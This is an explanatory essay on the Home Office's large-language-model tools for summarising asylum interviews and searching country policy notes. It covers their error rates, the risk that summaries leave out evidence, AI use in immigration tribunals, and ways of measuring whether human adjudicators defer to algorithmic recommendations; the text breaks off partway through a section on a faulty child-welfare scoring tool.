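Transcripts of asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, to summarise them. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool is meant to reduce caseworkers' mental effort and help them get to know a case, or refresh their memory of it, more quickly.

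The Asylum Policy Search tool works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask how the police in a particular country treat journalists. The tool finds and summarises relevant passages from the Home Office's documents on country conditions, mainly its Country Policy Information Notes.

Both tools write new text instead of retrieving existing text, so they can reword or omit facts that matter to a decision, as Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out. (The group, a British digital rights organisation, wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.) An ordinary search engine can miss a passage, but it does not reword the passages it finds.

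Caseworkers still have to read the originals. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible said that they must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026). The Home Office also says users of the policy search tool need to open the full country document. However, Alsherif and Deen (2026) write in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source. The two accounts are compatible, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. If she reads the summary first, she may pay most attention to the parts of the transcript it covers.

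Another problem with the policy search tool is that the country notes it summarises are themselves summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes the results as "summaries of summaries". Suppose a human rights group writes that police have beaten journalists in the capital, and that it could not get information from the provinces. The country note shortens this to "Reports of police beating journalists come mainly from the capital." The tool then answers the caseworker's question with "Journalists are mainly at risk in the capital." Each version looks like a fair summary of the one before, but a gap in the evidence has become a finding that the provinces are safer. A caseworker who opens the country note can correct the tool's wording, but she would also have to open the human rights group's report to learn that it could not get information from the provinces.

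Open Rights Group also objects that the notes are slow to update and that the tool draws almost entirely on Home Office documents. A caseworker who searched the notes by hand would have the same outdated information, so the software does not cause these faults. It could make them worse if its short answer discourages her from looking elsewhere.

### How an omission can decide a claim

Asylum claims often depend on whether the caseworker believes the claimant, and small details can affect that judgement. In an invented example, Karim Nasser, a newspaper reporter, says that police arrested him after a protest, held him for four days and beat him. When the interviewer asks for the date of the arrest, he says March 14. The transcript records a long pause, after which he asks the interpreter to repeat the question. He then explains that March 14 was the date of the protest and that the police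 came on April 14. A hospital letter in his file, dated April 20, describes injuries a few days old.

A summary of the interview might read: "The claimant attended a protest. He states that police arrested him on March 14, detained him for four days and beat him. He later received hospital treatment." Nasser did give that date, but the summary leaves out his correction. A caseworker who compares the summary with the hospital letter will find fresh injuries recorded a month after his apparent release. She may conclude that he invented the beating, although his corrected account fits the letter.

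The omission could also help him. If the summary gives only April 14, it leaves out the first answer and the pause, and the caseworker loses a possible reason for doubt. She might have thought that he was making up the date, or that he had misunderstood the interpreter. Either view could be reasonable, and choosing between them is part of her discretion, but she cannot make that choice if she does not know about the pause.

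Nothing in either summary would prompt her to look for the missing lines. A false statement may conflict with another document and make her suspicious, but a summary that leaves something out still reads smoothly. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, observes that people cannot see an omission unless they already know what should be there. Nasser would know. Claimants may correct the record of the interview, but they cannot see the summary.

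The caseworker's chance of finding the correction depends on how the software presents the transcript.

| What the caseworker sees | How she checks what is there | How she finds what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Index: "Arrest: pages 14, 31" | Opens two pages | Tries other search terms or reads the other pages |
| Quotation with a link: "It was March 14" (page 14) | Opens page 14 and sees the correction below the quotation | Reads the pages with no quotations |
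| New summary without page references | Searches the transcript for each statement | Reads the whole transcript |

An index doesn't describe the arrest, so the caseworker has to read Nasser's own words to learn about it. The quotation could mislead her as badly as the summary, because it stops just before he corrects himself, but she can discover this in a few seconds. A newly written summary is easier to read than either, but it is also the hardest of the three to check.

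All three can hide a passage that the software did not select. If Nasser mentions the date again on page 40, in an answer about his brother's wedding, the index may leave that page out. Page links in a summary would make its statements easier to check, but they would not lead her to page 40 either.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, comparing caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not.

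| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The tool cut the time caseworkers took to review a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision. The government estimates that the two tools together save around an hour per case, but that figure is the sum of results from separate pilots in different units.

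Illingworth sees a contradiction between the time saved and the minister's assurance that caseworkers read everything. The 23 minutes saved come from reviewing transcripts, so in his view the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This is a serious objection, but a summary could also save time for caseworkers who read the whole transcript, by sparing them a second reading or by giving them an outline that helps them read faster. Users told the Home Office that the summary worked as a refresher and showed them the basis of the claim, which fits this explanation. The Home Office did not report how much of each transcript people read, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right.

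The designers left page references out of the pilot's summaries to reduce technical complexity, and some users said this was why the tool saved them little time. These users may have been the most careful ones, since a caseworker notices missing references only when she tries to check something.

Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group using the Home Office's usual quality assurance system. They upheld a similar share of decisions made with and without each tool, and did not attribute any of the faulty decisions to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

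### Why the pilots could have missed a problem

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9 per cent to be inaccurate or incomplete, removed them, and sent those cases through the normal process. The pilot therefore could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary. The 23 minutes also do not include the specialists' time.

Removing those cases may also have made the tool look faster than it was. If the software made more mistakes on long or confused interviews, the specialists would have removed more of the difficult cases from the group with the tool. Nobody removed the equivalent cases from the comparison group.

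The samples were too small to detect moderate harm. Even if reviewers had checked all 334 cases with summaries and all 95 without, and had upheld about 75 per cent of each, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 10 percentage points. A fall from 75 to 68 per cent could easily have been mistaken for chance variation. Reviewers checked only some of the cases, so the margin was wider still. The Home Office acknowledges that the pilots were small and that it chose the units because they were available, not because they were representative. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test every group.

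Its evidence on over-reliance is weaker still, since it comes from 11 interviews about the summary tool and 10 about policy search. None of the people interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, and they thought this could not happen because the tool did not replace any stage of the process. But a caseworker who never learned about Nasser's correction would sincerely give the same answer, because she could only report an influence she had noticed.

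Both the Home Office and its critics cite the finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That survey had 26 responses from 60 caseworkers, so 23 per cent is about six people. The Home Office excluded a second survey because it had only six respondents in total. Low confidence is not necessarily a bad sign, because a caseworker who doubts a summary has a reason to open the transcript. The other 20 or so may have been right to trust summaries that specialists had checked, but they would have less reason to trust unchecked ones.

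Respondents were more divided on whether the tool met their needs. About 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65 per cent would continue using it, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. Those who wanted more could still consult the transcript, but the summaries seem to have worked better as an introduction to a case than as a substitute for its details.

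### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all its asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Specialists used to approve each summary before a caseworker read it, but now they check a sample afterwards.

Open Rights Group obtained the first results during a six-month investigation that used freedom of information requests and parliamentary questions. According to a Home Office response cited by Illingworth, specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

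The error rate depends on which review is used. At the first review, 45 of 203 summaries failed, or 22 per cent. If the second review is treated as final, the rate is 30 of 203, or 15 per cent. Open Rights Group describes both rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 16 to 28 per cent for the first rate and 10 to 20 per cent for the second. The first rate is clearly above 9 per cent. The second probably is too, but the pilot figure also has a margin of error.

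The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a summary was good enough, even though they were specialists with the transcript in front of them. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second review, 26 did not fail it. Busy caseworkers are unlikely to judge summaries more reliably.

The live reviews are harder to compare with the pilot because they use a different standard for failing a summary. Live reviewers score each summary on five criteria and fail it if they consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary by itself. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that had missing information.

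Reviewers might fail the version of Nasser's summary that gives March 14 as the date of arrest, because it contradicts his final answer. They would probably pass the version that gives April 14 and leaves out his hesitation, because it is accurate and useful for getting to know the case. The live failure rate may therefore not include many of the omissions that a caseworker is least likely to notice.

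Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3 per cent of summaries between April and July. That percentage is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The estimate assumes one summary for each of about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month. *Großbritannien*, an article in the Austrian magazine ZurZeit, puts the number of UK asylum claims in 2025 at about 82,100, or fewer than 7,000 a month. If the number of interviews was closer to that, the Home Office checked a larger share, though still under 1 per cent.

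In a random sample, the precision of the error rate depends almost entirely on the number of summaries checked, not their share of the total, so checking 203 out of 70,000 gives nearly the same margin of error as checking 203 out of 7,000. But checking such a small share protects hardly anyone from a bad summary. At a failure rate of 15 to 22 per cent, a caseworker with 20 summaries would have three or four unfit ones, and the specialists would probably check none of them.

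Other safeguards depend on the caseworkers. They can report bad summaries to a Home Office inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth warns against treating the low number as a sign of quality, since people under-report problems through voluntary channels. The regular quality checks on decisions cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted with the claim, but not the summary. A decision letter that mentions the transcript could therefore pass even if the caseworker took Nasser's date of arrest from the summary.

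The policy search tool has less oversight, although it has been in general use for longer. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. According to EIN, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that the testing had stopped. Norris said in another answer that the Home Office logs all users' questions and can audit them. The department could use those logs to compare a sample of the tool's answers with the country notes.

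The sampling results could also go out of date soon. Open Rights Group says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) describes the model as GPT-4, which OpenAI told WIRED it would retire in January. If the Home Office has to switch models, the error rate could rise or fall, and the 203 summaries would be a poor guide to the new model's accuracy.

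National figures do not show the expected gain in speed. Open Rights Group calculates that the average monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29 per cent longer. These figures do not establish that the tools slowed caseworkers down, because the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, leaving fewer cases to decide, and the department had also been losing staff. But ministers cannot cite them as evidence that the pilot's savings continued after the rollout.

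### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It said it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. "Navigate" is a good word for what an index helps a caseworker do, which is find the right page, but it is less accurate for a summary with no page references, which she can read instead of the page itself.

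Before the summary tool came into general use, ministers cited the pilot's results when asked about its accuracy. On April 20, 2026, Norris said that specialists had removed 9 per cent of the summaries and that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed the methods. That was a fair answer at the time, but the live samples are now better evidence of what caseworkers receive. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage of deployment.

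No independent body has inspected the tools specifically. The closest equivalent is *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report on a general inspection by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, which monitors the Home Office's work. Inspectors gathered the evidence between June and December 2025, before the summary tool's rollout. The Home Office had for more than two years missed its target of at least 75 per cent of interviews and decisions earning one of two acceptable quality scores. Tuckett attributes the decline in quality partly to managers who set productivity targets with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality.

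Those conditions make the summary tool riskier than it would be in a well-run office. A caseworker whose manager counts her decisions has a strong reason to read only the summary, and short training leaves her less able to tell what it might have left out. The pilots' finding that decision quality did not change is also less reassuring, because quality was already a concern.

The inspectorate told WIRED that it had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "varied". This was probably the policy search tool, since the summaries were not yet in general use. ZurZeit reports that inspectors also found improper use of Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. If so, caseworkers were using general chatbots as well as the tools the Home Office had tested for them.

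A fuller inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Open Rights Group, the inspectorate has asked the group for more information on the tools, but the inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering for the coming year. Open Rights Group has also commissioned a legal opinion, which found that the Home Office's use of the tools is likely to be unlawful.

### Copilot in the immigration tribunal

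If the Home Office refuses a claim, the claimant can usually appeal to an immigration judge. If a caseworker refused Nasser because of a bad summary, his lawyer could show the judge the correction in the transcript. But judges also have reasons to want shorter documents. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year earlier, and says judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing.

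Judges are officially allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to prepare for hearings and write decisions. Their training materials encourage them to use it to outline cases, index the parties' evidence and produce summaries with a timeline of events. It can also list the issues in dispute and copy them into a decision template. Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said in a training video that this work would leave judges better prepared for hearings.

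Judges must not use Copilot for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their decisions. HM Courts and Tribunals Service says that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not help to weigh evidence or arguments. But the training materials describe a wider use, and the line between organising a case and analysing it is hard to draw. To list the disputed issues in Nasser's appeal, the software has to identify what the parties disagree about. If it lists "whether police beat the appellant" but not "whether the interpreter misunderstood him", the judge's template starts with no section on the interpreter, and she can add one only if she notices that it is needed.

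According to Eastern Eye, judges may also use Copilot to check a decision for omissions. It reviews the decision against summaries of the evidence and submissions, and comments on how fully the decision deals with the matters they raise. This is useful if a judge has forgotten to answer one of the claimant's arguments.

Its value depends on what Copilot compares the decision with. Head Topics' *UK Immigration Judges Embrace AI to Speed Up Rulings, Sparking Debate*, an aggregator's account of the same practice, describes a comparison with the evidence itself. The difference could decide Nasser's appeal if the summary of his interview omits the correction and the judge, working from that summary, omits it too. If Copilot compares her decision with the summary, it will find nothing missing. If it compares the decision with the full transcript, it might find the correction, though it may still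 overlook it or treat it as unimportant.

Checking a draft decision against the software's summaries can therefore catch evidence the judge left out, but not evidence the summaries left out. Social Security's Insight has less of this problem when it compares a draft with the date of birth in the agency's records, because that date does not come from a summary of the same case.

The Upper Tribunal has accepted the use of closed tools such as Copilot for tasks like summarising, because they do not put confidential documents in the public domain. But a tool that keeps Nasser's transcript confidential can still leave the line that supports him out of its summary.

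### Does the source support the claim?

A reference can make AI-written text easier to check, but only if the source exists and supports the statement attached to it. Adjudicators face this problem because lawyers and government departments use legal research tools to prepare arguments. False citations have led the tribunals to change their rules. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a panel criticised legal representatives in two cases for their use of AI. The tribunal then amended the form that starts a judicial review. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives*, a lawyer must sign a statement that each authority cited in the form exists, can be found with the citation given, and supports the proposition of law for which it is cited.

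Anyone can search a database to check that a case exists and that its citation is correct, but learning whether the case supports an argument takes more work, because somebody has to read it. Suppose a research tool writes that "a corrected date does not by itself make a claimant unreliable" and cites a tribunal decision. The link opens to a real decision about a claimant who corrected a date, but the tribunal disbelieved him, partly because of the correction. A database search would confirm the citation without showing that the decision fails to support the tool's statement.

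Mondaq reports that around fifty cases involving fake citations have come to light in England and Wales, which shows that lawyers continue to rely on AI output without checking it, despite clear warnings from the courts. We can't tell from this count how often legal research tools make mistakes, because nobody knows how many citations lawyers checked and corrected before filing, or how many false ones the courts missed. The count probably also misses real cases cited for the wrong proposition, since these are harder to spot than invented ones, though Head Topics describes an immigration barrister accused of citing irrelevant cases as well as fictitious ones after using AI for research.

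Government departments can make the same mistake. In July 2026, a UK judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused the asylum claim of a Moroccan woman and her child. The case shows that a refusal can rely on a false source, and that an appeal may be the first time anyone looks for it. It is not evidence against either of the asylum tools in particular because, according to Bot Mutiny, WIRED did not say whether either was involved.

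The Home Office's pilot of the policy search tool provides little reassurance that the tool's answers match the country notes. Users reported that it gave them enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. In the survey, 79 per cent of the 39 respondents were confident that its answers accurately represented the notes, and two people (5 per cent) were not. Users could have formed these opinions without opening the notes. The Home Office did not report how often the notes supported the answers. It could have measured this by checking a few hundred answers against the notes they cited and counting those that did not match.

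Lawyers who appear before the tribunal must now personally vouch for the third test, and can expect to be referred to their regulator if they sign for a false authority. Caseworkers have no equivalent duty. The caseworker in Nasser's claim must read his transcript but, according to Alsherif and Deen, does not have to confirm that it supports the summary.

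## How can one tell whether an adjudicator is using judgement or deferring to the tool?

Caseworkers who used the Home Office's summaries said the software had not influenced them, but they could only report influence they had noticed. An agency whose tool recommends outcomes can measure the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, which does not depend on anyone's memory. This rate can mislead, because staff who reject 5 per cent of recommendations may not be thinking for themselves, and staff who reject none may be doing more than approving whatever is on the screen.

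### Two officers with the same override rate

Ruth and Colin, two invented officers, each decide the same 1,000 benefit claims with a tool that recommends "award" or "deny". The tool is right in 900 of them, and each officer overrides it 50 times. Ruth reads every file and overrides only wrong recommendations, so she corrects 50 of the tool's 100 mistakes and ends with 950 right decisions.

Colin doesn't read the files. He reverses 50 recommendations at random so that nobody can accuse him of rubber-stamping. Nine in ten recommendations are right, so he spoils about 45 right answers and corrects about 5 wrong ones. He ends with about 860 right decisions, compared with 900 if he had approved everything. Yet both officers have an override rate of 5 per cent.

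Deciding independently of the tool does not guarantee a better result. Meera, a third officer, decides every claim before she looks at the recommendation. She and the tool are each right in 90 per cent of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 81 per cent of claims and both are wrong in 1 per cent, so she overrides the tool in the other 18 per cent, or 180 claims. Half of these overrides correct the tool and half introduce a mistake, so she decides 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly. Ruth overrides the tool far less often than Meera and makes half as many mistakes.

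A sensible override rate also depends on how good the tool is, and many are much worse than the one in this example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six pretrial risk tools had an area under the curve of between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to miss court or offend than to someone who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A judge who overrode a tool of that quality in only 5 per cent of cases would probably leave many of its mistakes uncorrected.

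### What published override rates leave out

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a yearly report on technology and human rights, frontline staff entered answers during an interview, each answer was scored from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile and the help they could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 per cent of people fell into the first profile, 65 per cent into the second and 33 per cent into the third, and that the rules made profiles difficult to change.

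Staff who left a profile in place did not necessarily agree with it. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said the system should change. If clerks rarely changed a profile, they may have trusted the software, or they may have found changes difficult to make.

Clerks could also have used their discretion without an override, and a count of overrides would miss this. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. A clerk who thought a single mother belonged in a different profile could have chosen an answer with a different score so that the software would put her there.

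An overall override rate can also combine very different behaviour. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who overrode 18 per cent of recommendations. They rejected 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Advice to detain still seems to have had a considerable effect, despite the high rejection rate. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

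Judges' incentives can also change how often they override the tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. A lower override rate in those weeks probably reflected caution about voters more than a new opinion of the algorithm.

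The override rate is more informative when the tool changes but the cases stay the same. For example, US immigration officers overrode their software barely more often after it stopped recommending release, which suggests that many of them were deferring to it.

### Comparing decisions with and without the tool

To measure deference, one needs to know what the adjudicator would have decided without the recommendation, which a randomised trial can estimate. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the first-appearance judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores three risks (missing court, a new crime and a new violent crime), and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail.

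*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 1,891 cases. The tool produced a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The last three rows below follow from the paper's counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
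| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in 75.5 per cent after seeing it. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), removing roughly a fifth of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

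The trial also gives a real example of effects that cancel out. Cash bail became more common when the tool recommended it and less common when it did not, so the overall rate stayed almost the same. An official who checked only the overall rate would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

One method is to ask people for a decision before and after they see the advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, gave members of the public short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer's prediction, which they knew to be right 68 per cent of the time, and answered again. The advice had a small effect, mostly moving participants toward predicting that the defendant would not reoffend.

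In later experiments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or paid them for accuracy. Neither made participants more likely to follow the advice, but paying them to follow it did. Comparing each person's answers before and after the advice reveals individual changes of mind, which the Dane County trial could only estimate on average. It may understate deference, though, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, whereas an adjudicator often sees the recommendation before forming an opinion.

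### How a trial can change the judge

Trials have a related weakness. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a trial's design can alter how readily a judge follows the tool. The one judge in the Dane County trial saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. The usual analysis treats cases as independent, but a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore a tool that is missing from half of them. The judge might also learn patterns from the scored cases and apply them to the rest, which would make the two groups look more alike.

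Raji and Liu express the first possibility as an equation:

chance of following the tool in the next case = baseline + an amount that grows with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw its advice

In the simplest version of the model, the judge ignores the tool until the share of cases with a recommendation passes a certain level, and then follows it every time. If that level is 60 per cent, a trial that provides recommendations in half of the cases will show no effect. If a court relied on this result and introduced the tool in every case, its judge would follow every recommendation.

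They model two other ways a judge might respond to the tool. A judge with limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings may follow fewer of them as they become more common, so the researchers' choice of cut-off for these warnings affects the result. A judge who learns that the tool has made mistakes may trust it less afterwards, so a trial of an inaccurate version could underestimate the influence of a better one.

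The paper supports these claims with proofs and a simulation based on the Dane County data, not with a new trial. It shows that a standard trial can mislead, but not that the Dane County judge behaved in any of these ways. A trial with several judges could test for this by giving some the recommendation in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters, a comparison that is impossible with one judge. If judges in the second group followed each recommendation more readily, Raji and Liu's concern would be justified.

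### Measuring deference when there is nothing to override

Search results, summaries and suggested questions have no override rate because they recommend no outcome. Most other measures still work with some adjustment.

| Measure | If the tool recommends an outcome | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Count the recommendations that officials reject | Not available |
| Known errors | Include wrong recommendations in a set of closed files | Leave evidence out of a summary, or misstate it |
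| Decisions with and without the tool | Compare outcomes | Compare outcomes and the evidence officials cite |
| Evidence threshold | Test officials on files with agreed answers | Do the same |
| Time on the file | Check whether officials open the evidence before accepting | Check whether they open pages the tool did not select |
| Reasons | Look for facts that the tool's explanation lacks | Look for facts that the summary lacks |
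| Variation between officials | Compare the spread of outcomes before and after the tool | Do the same |

The most direct test is to show adjudicators recommendations that the researcher knows are wrong, without telling them, and compare their decisions with those of adjudicators working without the tool. The comparison is needed because people also make mistakes without help. Suppose reviewers agree that 100 closed claims deserved an award. Examiners who work alone deny 20 of them, and examiners who see a wrong recommendation of "deny" on each file deny 50. The 50 per cent error rate overstates the tool's effect, because examiners would have made some of those mistakes anyway. A fairer estimate is that the tool misled them in 30 of the 80 claims they would otherwise have decided correctly, or 38 per cent.

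To test whether caseworkers defer to a summary, the researcher can remove an important fact from it. In the invented asylum claim of Karim Nasser, she could give caseworkers the full transcript and a summary that omits his correction of the date of his arrest. If 18 out of 20 caseworkers find the correction when they have only the transcript and 8 find it when they also have the summary, the summary has caused about half of them to miss it. Researchers should not plant such errors in live cases, because a claimant could lose protection. They can use closed files or study accidental errors, as Bushway and colleagues did with miscalculated sentencing recommendations.

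Measuring how much evidence a person requires before deciding can reveal a tool's influence when measuring accuracy does not, as it did in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. But someone who copies some of the tool's answers can appear to require less evidence, so researchers should vary the advice. An examiner who now accepts weaker evidence for an award will make more awards whatever the tool recommends, while one who copies the tool will make more when it recommends "award" and fewer when it recommends "deny". The test requires each person to decide many files with agreed answers, which few offices have.

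The time an adjudicator spends on a case is easy to record but can be misleading. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), bail hearings in the large urban courts it examines last from two to five minutes. Hearings in the mid-Atlantic city were about as short, but the judges there had usually decided beforehand from a written report, so timing the hearing would have missed most of their thinking. Time is also better evidence that judgement was absent than that it was used. An examiner who approves a denial after 40 seconds cannot have read Thomas Hale's 640 pages, but a file left open for an hour may not have been read either. A log of the pages the examiner opened would be more useful, especially if it showed that she looked at pages the tool had not selected.

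Written reasons can be good evidence of independent work when they contain something the tool left out. If a decision discusses Nasser's correction and the summary does not mention it, the caseworker must have found it elsewhere. The absence of such details is much weaker evidence of deference, since a caseworker who checks a good summary against the transcript may have nothing to add. Short or formulaic reasons do not help. Kentucky's judges could satisfy the law with "flight risk", and software can now write longer reasons for an official who has read nothing.

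Variation between officials is the hardest sign to interpret. Suppose examiners in one office each award between 20 and 60 per cent of similar claims, and after the office adopts a summary tool they all award about 40 per cent. The summaries may have drawn everyone's attention to evidence that some examiners used to miss, or everyone may now rely on the summaries and miss the same evidence. Deliberately leaving evidence out of some summaries would help to distinguish these explanations, because examiners whose decisions became more alike through more careful reading should notice that something was missing.

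### Do overrides improve decisions?

Even a perfect measure of independence would not show whether the adjudicator's own judgement is good. In bail cases, researchers can compare decisions with what defendants later did, but only for those whom judges released.

Court records can make a good judge look bad because they don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 20 defendants whom the tool would have detained, and 8 of them commit crimes. She also detains 20 whom the tool would have released, 12 of whom would have committed crimes. Her overrides have reduced the number of offenders at large by four, but the records will show only the eight she released against the tool's advice.

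Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm therefore performs equally well on this measure, even if the judge is more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

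Some of those low-scoring defendants stayed in jail, so Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. In an invented example, judges who release 80 per cent of a low-scoring group see misconduct from 14 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see 15 per cent. If the pattern continues, releasing the whole group would lead to misconduct by about 16 per cent. Because each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, the estimate applies to every judge.

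They found that overrides led to an average of 2.4 percentage points (15 per cent) more pretrial misconduct than the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Most of the judges therefore resembled Colin. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. In the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues report the same division and add that the better judges were also fairer than the algorithm.

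The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

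Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but they warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify which ones are good. This makes it hard for an agency to let the best judges override the tool and restrict the rest. Age, politics and years of experience did not predict which judges were better, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

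The Dane County trial reached a less discouraging conclusion about the human judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe how defendants who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation removes much of the problem. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants without the tool, of whom 60 behave and 15 do not, and 75 of another 100 with it, of whom 62 behave and 13 do not. Nobody knows how many of each hundred would have behaved if released, but the number should be about the same in both groups, so with the tool she imposes needless bail on two fewer people and makes two fewer bad releases.

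In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions without making them significantly more or less accurate, as measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following the tool automatically would probably have been worse. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent, and many of the additional people facing bail would have behaved if released. They also had Llama 3, a language model, decide from the same information, and its decisions were harsher than the judge's too.

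Whether the judge or the tool does better depends on how much weight one gives to each mistake. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that leads to a missed date. For new violent crime, they favour the judge even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as a release that leads to such a crime. These are interim results from around 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. Because the trial covered only one judge, one also cannot tell whether that judge was one of the talented minority or the tool was poor.

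### When the tool is broken

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test what people do when a tool malfunctions, which neither bail study did. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. From August 2016, software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. If the score for entering care was 18 or above, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had caused the software to use some wrong information when calculating the scores.

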